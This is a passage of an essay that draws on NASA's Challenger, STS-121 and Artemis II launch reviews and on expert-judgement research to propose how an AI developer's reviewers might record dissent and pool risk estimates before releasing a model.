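The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings failed to close it. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the day before the launch from documents and testimony. The witnesses had reputations to protect, but they agree on most of the sequence of events.

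At about 1 p.m. on 27 January, NASA managers asked everyone involved to name any obstacle to a launch the next morning. Nobody mentioned the boosters. The people most likely to object were engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and they didn't meet to discuss the cold forecast until about 2.30 p.m.

That evening the engineers held a conference call from Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. They argued that cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them slower to seal the joint. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, more soot had blown past the seals than on any other flight. The forecast now put the O-rings at about 29°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice.

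George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that the data didn't establish that temperature had an effect, since gas had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F. Hardy's promise had given Thiokol something close to a veto, so the launch now depended on whether the company maintained its objection. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour.

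About ten engineers and four managers took part in this caucus. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

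Mason then polled only the managers, leaving out the engineers who disagreed. He told the commission that a unanimous decision was already impossible and that he had heard everyone's opinion. When the chairman asked whether any engineer had expressed a change of mind, Mason answered, "Not per se, no." He thought he knew two of them well enough to tell that they supported the launch. All four managers favoured launching, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA as the company's recommendation.

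The burden of proof had also been reversed. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to prove that its hardware was ready to fly. That night, as Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the cold would make the seals fail, because five of them held during the flight itself. An engineer who put the chance of a failure at 15% could not have proved the launch either safe or unsafe, so the decision would have followed the default, which was now to launch.

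When Thiokol rejoined the call, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly was still opposed but felt he had already done all he could. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, was also opposed and refused to sign the recommendation. But he had not heard the caucus, and he thought the engineers might have re-examined their data and found it acceptable, though in fact they had not changed their minds.

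After the call, McDonald argued again for a delay. The NASA managers said they would pass on his concerns, and he assumed this included the O-rings. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas that might cause NASA to lose some of the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered resolved at his level. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, about the O-ring concern. Lucas remembered hearing that Thiokol and Marshall had a unanimous position. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who gave the final order to launch, knew that Thiokol had first recommended against it.

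The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited. Both statements are easier to make after an accident, so they are weaker evidence than the record of who told whom. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, but Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had affected him much. A poll of everyone in the room would have exposed the disagreement, whatever part groupthink or commercial pressure played.

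### Two refusals in writing

NASA handled dissent differently before the shuttle flight STS-121 in July 2006. Falling foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and a large piece came off again on the next flight. For STS-121, the worry was the ice-frost ramps, the foam covering 34 brackets on the tank. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that NASA rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic" on its risk matrix, meaning their foam would probably cause catastrophic damage to a shuttle over the life of the programme.

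The final review lasted two days. William Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, said at a press conference afterwards that he had polled every member of the review board (SpaceRef, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)*, 2006). All were "go" except the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, had taken part in the review and decided to launch.

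The managers then had to sign a certificate containing the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese and O'Connor crossed those words out and wrote their own. Scolese remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but did not intend to appeal "for this mission", because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued. O'Connor was also "no go" because the vehicle could be lost, but wrote that he accepted Griffin's decision and concurred with proceeding. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that NASA made the certificate public.

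O'Connor and Scolese treated the ramp design and the crew's safety as separate questions. They thought NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, but in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they also said they believed the crew could return safely. In formal consensus meetings, people call this "standing aside", which means that a participant still disagrees but will not block the decision. A chair who asked only "any objections?" would have heard nothing from such a participant. Scolese also worded his acceptance to cover only one flight, so NASA couldn't treat it as general approval of the ramps.

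Griffin explained that he overruled them partly because he doubted the danger was "probable". The shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had caused neither of the two shuttle losses. That record doesn't rule out a serious risk. If each flight had carried a 2.6% chance of a loss from the ramps, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 114 flights without one. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5% over the next two flights and 34% over the next 16. Griffin wanted to fly only a few times before a redesign, while the "probable" rating covered the life of the programme. He and the people he overruled could therefore have disagreed about that rating even if they estimated the same risk per flight.

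He also said that he would have had to think harder about putting a crew aboard if they could not have taken refuge on the station. He accepted a risk to the programme because NASA needed the shuttles to finish building the station before their planned retirement in 2010. He told reporters that "advisors advise" and the administrator decides.

The process brought the dispute to the right person. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, thought the risk was acceptable for a few flights but too great for him to accept alone, so he sent the decision up to Griffin. In 1986, Mulloy and Reinartz had not passed their dispute up. But even in 2006, a summary could hide some of the dissent. Gerstenmaier told reporters that "really no one objects", while NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that called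 the risk unacceptable.

Discovery launched on 4 July and brought its crew home safely.

### The Artemis II heat shield

The four astronauts who flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026 had no such refuge if their heat shield failed during re-entry. Artemis I had flown without a crew in 2022, and its shield had come back with pieces missing. NASA found that gas had built up inside the shield's material, Avcoat, and cracked it. NASA decided to keep the shield already built for Artemis II and shorten the capsule's path through the atmosphere, so that the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Artemis II's shield let even less gas escape than Artemis I's.

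NASA had appointed an independent team to review its investigation. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on that team, said in an interview carried by KEYT that the spacecraft had "a deviant heat shield", but he believed NASA had the problem under control. TechSpot reported that his doubts had eased when he saw how closely NASA's computer model matched the damage on Artemis I. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut and a heat-shield specialist, called the model simplistic. He argued that it could predict when cracks would start but not the stresses that make them grow. He also objected that NASA had not tested the new path on an uncrewed flight, according to Scientific American.

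On 8 January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, brought both men together with the agency's experts for a meeting of more than three hours. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he had expected to discuss the technical problems, but Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, and Camarda could not present his case. This is one participant's account, and Isaacman may already have known Camarda's arguments, since Camarda had been warning the agency for months. Even so, while such a meeting can explain a decision, it is unlikely to improve one that has already been declared final.

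The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reported that two concerned former astronauts, presumably Camarda and Olivas, "appeared to accept" the decision after the meeting. Camarda's account makes clear that he did not. As in the Thiokol caucus, someone had inferred agreement from behavior. Camarda was an outside critic, so we can learn little from his case about dissent within NASA, and it's unclear whether anyone inside the agency opposed the flight at its readiness review.

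The shield protected the crew. NASA later counted nine spots where charred material had broken away, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the shield had performed in line with its predictions. Engineers were still testing samples in October 2026.

### Make every reviewer answer

The cases differ in who answered, what they answered and what would happen if they said nothing.

| Case | Who gave an answer | Question | Default | Did dissent reach the person deciding? |
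|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Four Thiokol managers, then anyone on the call who chose to speak | In effect, can you prove it is unsafe? | Launch | No |
| STS-121 | Every member of the review board | Are you go, and will you appeal? | No concurrence without a signature | Yes, before the decision |
| Artemis II, January meeting | No known poll | Can NASA answer its critics? | Fly as planned | Yes, but after the decision |

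An AI developer can borrow the best parts of the 2006 review. The chair would write down the proposed decision, including who gets the model and with which safeguards, and ask each reviewer by name for one of three written answers: agree, disagree but accept the decision, or object. Reviewers who disagree or object would give a reason. The developer would not release the model until every reviewer had answered.

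In the earlier example with five estimates, the reviewers at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% might agree to a general release. The reviewer at 3% might disagree but accept a release only to customers whose identity the company has checked. That is a different proposal, so the reviewers need to answer it in a separate round. The reviewer at 20% might object to both. The chair should then report that the panel has no consensus, instead of holding more meetings until the last reviewer gives in.

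The chair should also require reviewers who confer privately and return with a new position to report their old position, who changed their mind, who didn't, and what new fact or argument persuaded those who did. If NASA had required this of Thiokol, Kilminster would have had to say that the engineers had not withdrawn their objection.

This kind of consensus will often fail, and one overcautious reviewer can hold up a safe model. A deadline limits the delay. If an objection remains when the deadline passes, the chair sends the dispute to the chief executive with the objector's own statement attached, and the release stays on hold until the chief executive decides. This prevents the reviewer from blocking the release indefinitely, and the majority gains nothing by waiting for the reviewer to give up.

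### Judge the decision, not the result

A bad decision can still turn out well. After Artemis II splashed down, Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* concluded that NASA's "bet paid off", but one safe return is only weak evidence of how risky the flight was. Suppose, with invented figures, that one expert had put the chance of losing the crew at 1% and another at 10%, and that an observer thought each equally likely to be right. The crew would return safely 99% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so a safe return should lower the observer's belief in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 48%.

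The count of damaged spots is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that a shorter path would reduce the damage, and the flight could have proved this wrong without killing anyone. The drop from 103 spots to nine is a good reason to trust NASA's account of the cause. It is a weaker answer to Camarda's objection that NASA should have learned this on a flight without a crew.

Before Challenger, successful flights misled people in this way. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier missions, and each of those shuttles came home. Mason told the commission that tests showed a seal could survive about three times the erosion seen on the coldest flight, which he took as a substantial margin. Feynman asked how the erosion on one flight could show that the next flight's would not be three times as bad. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so a safe landing with a damaged seal was closer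 to a warning than to a successful test.

A disaster doesn't prove that a decision was bad, either. If a company applies its 2% threshold correctly and releases 50 models that each carry an independent 1% risk of severe harm, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Investigators would then find a reviewer who had worried about the model involved, but they could have found one for most of the other 49 too.

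Lucas made a version of this argument after the Challenger accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, he and four colleagues still believed the process had been good despite the explosion. They were right that an explosion alone doesn't prove a process was bad, but the strongest criticisms would apply even if the seals had held. Thiokol's managers left the engineers out of the poll, the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, and the officials who gave the order never heard that the company had first advised against it.

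A company can judge its own launches the same way by giving the file from a past decision to people who don't know how the release turned out and asking what they would have done. This won't work for a famous accident, but most releases are obscure enough, at least to outside assessors. The company should include releases that went well, since nobody would otherwise investigate them.

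## Combine probability estimates into one number

When a panel fails to reach consensus, the company can use a formula to combine the reviewers' final estimates into one number and compare it with its release threshold. The choice of formula can determine whether the model is released. For estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%, one common formula gives 4.9% and two others give about 1%. With a 2% threshold, the company would hold the model under the first formula and release it under the other two.

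### Three pooling formulas

The arithmetic mean (the plain average) of these reviewers' estimates is 4.9%. The median, the middle estimate when they are listed from lowest to highest, is 1%.

The logarithmic pool uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% probability is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The company multiplies the reviewers' odds together and, with five reviewers, takes the fifth root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

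(0.0010 × 0.0030 × 0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0119

Odds of 0.0119 are a probability of about 1.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, hence the name.

The formulas differ greatly in how much the lowest and highest estimates affect the result. The last two columns of the table show what happens when one reviewer's estimate changes and the other four stay the same.

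| Formula | Pooled estimate | Decision at 2% | What the highest reviewer must say for a hold | Pooled estimate if the lowest reviewer says one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.9% | Hold | More than 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Median | 1.0% | Release | No answer is high enough | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.2% | Release | More than about 79% | 0.3% |

The mean is the right answer if one of the five reviewers is right and the company has no idea which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the alarmed reviewer's 20% estimate is correct, which contributes four percentage points to the mean. The mean suits a launch decision because the expected loss from release rises in proportion to the probability of harm, so a small chance that the alarmed reviewer is right can account for most of that loss.

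The logarithmic pool makes more sense if all five have read the same evidence and each has misjudged the risk by some factor. An estimate ten times too high then roughly cancels one that is ten times too low, and the 20% is probably too high. But the pool is sensitive to differences between tiny numbers. Few people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, yet the table shows that lowering one estimate from the first to the second cuts the pooled estimate by three-quarters.

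A report of zero is worse because its odds are zero, which makes the product and the pooled estimate zero even if the other four reviewers report a high risk. The company can replace zeros with a minimum value, but the pooled estimate then depends on the minimum it chooses. If the lowest reviewer reports zero, a minimum of 0.01% gives a pooled estimate of 0.7%, and a minimum of one in a million gives 0.3%. The company should set the minimum before anyone sends an estimate, and ask anyone who reports zero to explain how they ruled out the harm.

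The median protects the company from errors such as a misplaced decimal point. But it would stay at 1% even if the fifth reviewer said 99%, so it is a poor choice when only one person may have noticed a danger.

The logarithmic pool handles late evidence more consistently than the mean does. Suppose a safeguard fails a test the night before launch, and everyone agrees that this triples the odds of severe harm. The pool rises from 1.2% to 3.4% whether the reviewers update their estimates before pooling or the company updates the pooled figure. The mean rises to 11.1% in the first case and 13.3% in the second. These two results differ because a failed test should also increase the company's trust in the reviewers who expected trouble, but a plain mean keeps all reviewers' weights equal.

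The mean seems the best default for severe harms if the panel has checked the highest estimate for mistakes and heard the reasons for it. If the reviewer who gave that estimate can't explain it, the case for the logarithmic pool is stronger. The company should choose its formula before it sees the estimates. Otherwise, an executive who wants to launch could pick the formula that permits it. The extra test described earlier was worth running at risks between about 0.87% and 4.5%, so if the company could run it, both the median and the logarithmic pool would lead to a test instead of a release.

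### Extremizing

All three formulas give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. That can be a mistake when reviewers hold separate pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin that could have any bias, each equally likely. Two forecasters estimate the chance that it will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one toss land heads, which raised their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined estimate is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined estimate is 3/4.

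Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled estimate away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, in which p is the pooled estimate:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, the odds stay the same, and if a is about 1.6, the probability in the coin example rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

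Baron and colleagues give two reasons to push an average away from 50%. First, errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle. Second, forecasters who know they lack information sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50%, which affects both the mean and the median. Each forecaster may be well calibrated, but the group knows more than any one member, so it can justifiably be more confident.

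They tested the formula on a forecasting competition with almost 2,000 participants, who answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The best value of a was 2.43 for the average forecast of people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, and 3.08 for everyone else's. This difference fits the theory, since people who know less are missing more information. Extremizing reduced the more expert group's Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.187 to 0.148. They fitted a to the same questions they used for scoring, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

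The push doesn't always help, even in theory. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for a closely related pool, that when forecasters hold different information, a slight push is more likely to improve the estimate than to worsen it, but the right correction in a particular case can be in the opposite direction. Baron and colleagues also found later cases where the best value of a was below 1 because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this opposite correction anti-extremizing.

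A launch panel has good reason not to extremize at all. If the reviewers have shared their evidence, as they should have by the time they send final estimates, little information is missing. In Baron and colleagues' model, a should be 1 when forecasters know they have all the evidence. Suppose five reviewers read the same safeguards report and all put the risk at 3%. With a at 2.5, the formula turns this into 0.02%, and the company releases a model it would have held, although nobody has learned anything.

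The formula can also move estimates of rare harms in the wrong direction. It moves any estimate below 50% towards zero, which makes sense only if people started at about 50% and the evidence brought them down. Reviewers might instead start at 0.1%, the risk they would expect from a typical new model. If two of them find independent faults, and each fault alone raises the risk to 1%, both together raise it to about 9%. But extremizing their shared estimate of 1% with a = 2 gives 0.01%. The correction should move the estimate away from the starting estimate, which here means upwards.

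The competition's value of 2.43 would reduce the five reviewers' mean from 4.9% to 0.07%. Any value above about 1.3 would turn the hold into a release. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right value, so whoever chose it would in effect be choosing whether to launch.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The nuclear industry learned in the 1980s how much one high estimate can matter. Regulators needed to know how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are so rare that the answer depends heavily on expert judgement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It asked individual experts where earthquakes might start and how strongly the ground would shake, and its staff combined the answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)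 studied most of the same sites. Its teams of geoscientists assessed where earthquakes might start, but its analysts estimated ground motion by combining a few models.

The two studies' mean estimates of seismic hazard differed significantly for most sites, but their medians were much closer. The difference caused "considerable consternation" because it affected policy, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Several later comparisons failed to fully explain the difference.

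Part of the explanation was the model chosen by Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert. Livermore had recognised by 1987 that this model could dominate the upper end of its results, according to a US Department of Energy (1992) standard for hazard studies. The largest values contribute most to a mean, so this expert could raise the mean while barely changing the median. The launch reviewer who estimated 20% has the same effect on the five reviewers' estimates. Without that reviewer, the mean falls from 4.9% to 1.1%, but the median falls only from 1% to 0.65%.

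EPRI's mean may be unreliable too, so we can't conclude that EPRI was right and Livermore was wrong. The Department of Energy also warned that EPRI, with only three ground-motion models, might have understated the uncertainty. A study may have no outlier only because it didn't consult anyone whose estimate would have been one.

### An integrator instead of an average

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that such studies disagreed mainly because of procedure rather than seismology. They objected to deciding in advance to weight every expert equally, because one indefensibly high probability could "swamp out" everyone else's judgement. Even the expert who gave that probability might not think the combined estimate represented the field.

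*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) proposes an alternative for the most contentious questions, called a technical facilitator/integrator. This is usually a team of two or three people with expertise in the subject, in hazard analysis and in eliciting probabilities from experts. The integrator has to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the views that the whole informed scientific community would hold if it had the same data and discussions as the panel.

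Each expert first evaluates all the competing models and gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty. Supporters of a model can come to defend it, but a panel member shouldn't advocate for just one. Each expert then estimates how opinion is distributed in the wider community. Experts who disagree about the science can still agree about that distribution. At one of the committee's workshops, experts differed over which single ground-motion model they would use, but gave very similar weights when asked to weight several models.

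Equal weights remain the preferred result, but the integrator has to check that the experts are equally credible, share evidence to a similar degree and are a fair sample of the community. If they aren't, the integrator can set unequal weights, or use what the committee called "weighing" instead of "weighting". For example, if two experts differ only because one accepts a piece of evidence that the other considers irrelevant, the integrator can examine their reasons and give more credence to the better-supported view, instead of averaging their estimates with a fixed formula.

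Outliers are the hardest case. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that expert a fifth of the total weight, but an integrator who simply overrules the expert is acting as another panelist. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how many people outside the panel share the expert's view. If even the outlier accepts that only about one in a hundred do, the integrator can give the view a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.

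Giving the 20% estimate a weight of 1/100 and dividing the rest equally among the other four launch reviewers produces a pooled estimate of about 1.3%, so the company releases the model. The pooled estimate passes 2% once that weight reaches about 1/21. The launch therefore depends on whether at least one in 21 informed experts would share that reviewer's alarm, which is a more useful question for the panel to debate than the average.

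This method could discount a reviewer who alone saw a safeguard fail, even though most experts might agree after seeing the same test. The committee therefore counted people with few supporters as outliers only if they also lacked solid data or reasoning for their view. In the launch of a secret model, almost nobody outside the company is informed, so the integrator has to guess what outsiders would think. A method that faithfully represents the wider community's opinion will also reproduce errors that most of its members share.

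The role also gives one small team a lot of power. The integrator runs the discussion, judges who is an outlier and, in rare cases, can reduce an expert's weight or remove them from the panel. Budnitz and colleagues insisted that the integrator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the science, but in a close case the distinction may be hard to see. As safeguards, they want the integrator to discuss the criteria for removal with the panel beforehand and document the reasons for the combined estimate, and they want outside reviewers to follow the process as it happens.

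Cost is another objection. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the recommendations expected the full procedure to be used almost exclusively for major critical facilities. Cheaper versions in the guidance have proved useful too, and the NRC reported 15 years later that many hazard studies had used the guidance as their framework. This shows that the method is workable, but not that its estimates are accurate, because the earthquakes that would test them are so rare. An AI developer could use an integrator for its most dangerous models and a fixed formula for routine releases.

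### What to send with the number

A chief executive who sees only a combined estimate of 4.9% can't tell whether five reviewers said roughly 5% or four said 3% or less and one said 20%. In the first case, everyone thinks the model is too risky. In the second, the decision depends on one person's reasons, which the company may be able to check.

The integrator should therefore send the executive all five estimates, show how the decision changes under the other two formulas, and explain that the mean would be low enough to permit release if the highest estimate fell to 5.6% or below. The alarmed reviewer's reasons are the most important thing to include, in that person's own words and with the best reply from the others. The reviewer with the lowest estimate should give reasons too, since an unjustified 0.1% can be just as wrong as an unjustified 20%.

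Even a full list of probabilities doesn't show how much of each estimate comes from evidence and how much from guesswork. Lohn (2026) proposes two further measures in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

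Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three hidden sides, and looking at them would close it.

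A company would ask each reviewer to divide 100% among evidence for severe harm, evidence against it, and what remains unknown. Suppose one reviewer answers 20% for, 80% against and nothing unknown, while another answers 2% for, 8% against and 90% unknown. If each assumes that the unknown part would split in the same proportions as the known part, both estimate a 20% probability of severe harm. But another test would be much more useful to the second reviewer, who has far more left to learn.

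The measures can also show where two groups disagree. Lohn discusses two groups whose estimates of existential catastrophe from AI were 0.1% and 25%. Both could have the same belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group had almost none. They would then agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, and should spend their time on the evidence against it. This is only a possible explanation of their estimates, because nobody asked these groups the extra questions.

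Showing each reviewer's answers separately is safer than combining them. Lohn works through an example with two independent experts, one who assigns 15% to catastrophe and one who assigns 20%, with both assigning the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule spreads the conflicting part of their answers proportionally over the rest, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as unknown, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules are for independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool. He acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that people have less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability.

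The company also should not compare plausibility with its 2% threshold, because it derived that threshold for a probability. A reviewer who considers 90% of the question unknown will give a plausibility of at least 90%, so almost any new model would fail. When much of the question is unknown, the company would do better to look for a test that could reduce the unknown part, and to hold the model while the test runs.

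## Weight reviewers by their track record

Pooling formulas usually start by giving every reviewer the same weight. Past accuracy is a natural reason to change the weights. If the reviewer who put the risk at 20% has been wrong about most checkable claims, the company may want to give that estimate less weight than the others.

The best-known method for weighting experts by their accuracy is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

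### How the classical model sets the weights

The analyst asks each expert seed questions from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the expert doesn't. In one study of food poisoning, the analysts asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

For each question, the expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation that follows.

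The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those percentages. If N is the number of seeds, s the share of true answers that fell in an interval and p the share that should have, the analyst calculates:

2N × the sum over the four intervals of s ln(s/p)

The analyst then uses the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to calculate the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by luck.

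The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. If an interval has probability p and covers a share r of this extended range, the score is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four intervals, averaged over the questions.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

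Suppose reviewers A and B each answer ten seed questions about test scores, each with a range of 0 to 100. A typically answers 30, 50 and 70, while B typically answers 40, 50 and 60. Six of the ten true answers fall outside B's ranges.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the lowest value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 5 | 2 |
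| Above the highest value | 0 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0013 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.0015 |
| Share of the weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score but barely offsets the poor calibration. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B. If A puts the probability of severe harm at 1% and B puts it at 20%, the company holds the model when equal weights give 10.5%, but releases it when the weights in the table give 1.1%.

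Ten seed questions can expose a reviewer as bad as B, but not one who is much better. A reviewer can still score about 0.31 when three true answers fall outside their ranges instead of the expected one. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten seed questions reveal only large differences, and defends the number as a compromise that saves the experts time.

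### How much the weights gain

Performance weights look best when tested on the same seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017) found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of 33 studies. This is an easy test because the analyst has already fitted the weights to the answers.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested how well performance weights worked on questions that hadn't been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time. Using the same test, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found a significant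 advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke objected that removing one seed favours the experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gave heads an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, so they have equal weights and their average is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The weighted average then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail.

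In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke set the weights using half of the seed questions in each of 13 studies and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of this happening by luck at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and for 20 or more it is about 0.5%. Each study also counts twice, with the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than either figure suggests.

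The 2017 paper reports a better test. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about 0.1% of the time. The combined score for performance weights, calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the seeds that set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

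The gain came from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance weights produced worse calibration, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That may be a good trade when estimating sea-level rise, but it is less attractive for a launch, where the worst mistake is a range that leaves out the disaster.

The combined score also sets the weights, so the test may favour Cooke's method, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out about an earlier comparison. The distance between the middle estimate and the true value is a fairer measure. Cooke and colleagues compared both pools with a plain average of the experts' middle values. That average's typical error was 1.65 times the error with performance weights and 1.46 times the error with equal weights. The ratio of these figures suggests that errors were about 13% larger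 with equal weights than with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them, which a company can do without track records.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary if experts differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The differences in skill are real in most panels, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of panels may have none.

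Real differences between reviewers can still be hard to measure with a few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out each possible set of three seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on which seeds were left out. Economists who combine forecasts similarly often find that a plain average is more accurate than one with weights estimated from a short record.

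Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research that supports it. Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments can show whether unequal weights are useful. They were responding to *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), which criticized their earlier evaluation for ignoring the public data on experts' performance. The data are reasonable evidence of a modest gain on questions that resemble the seeds.

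### Finding seed questions for a launch

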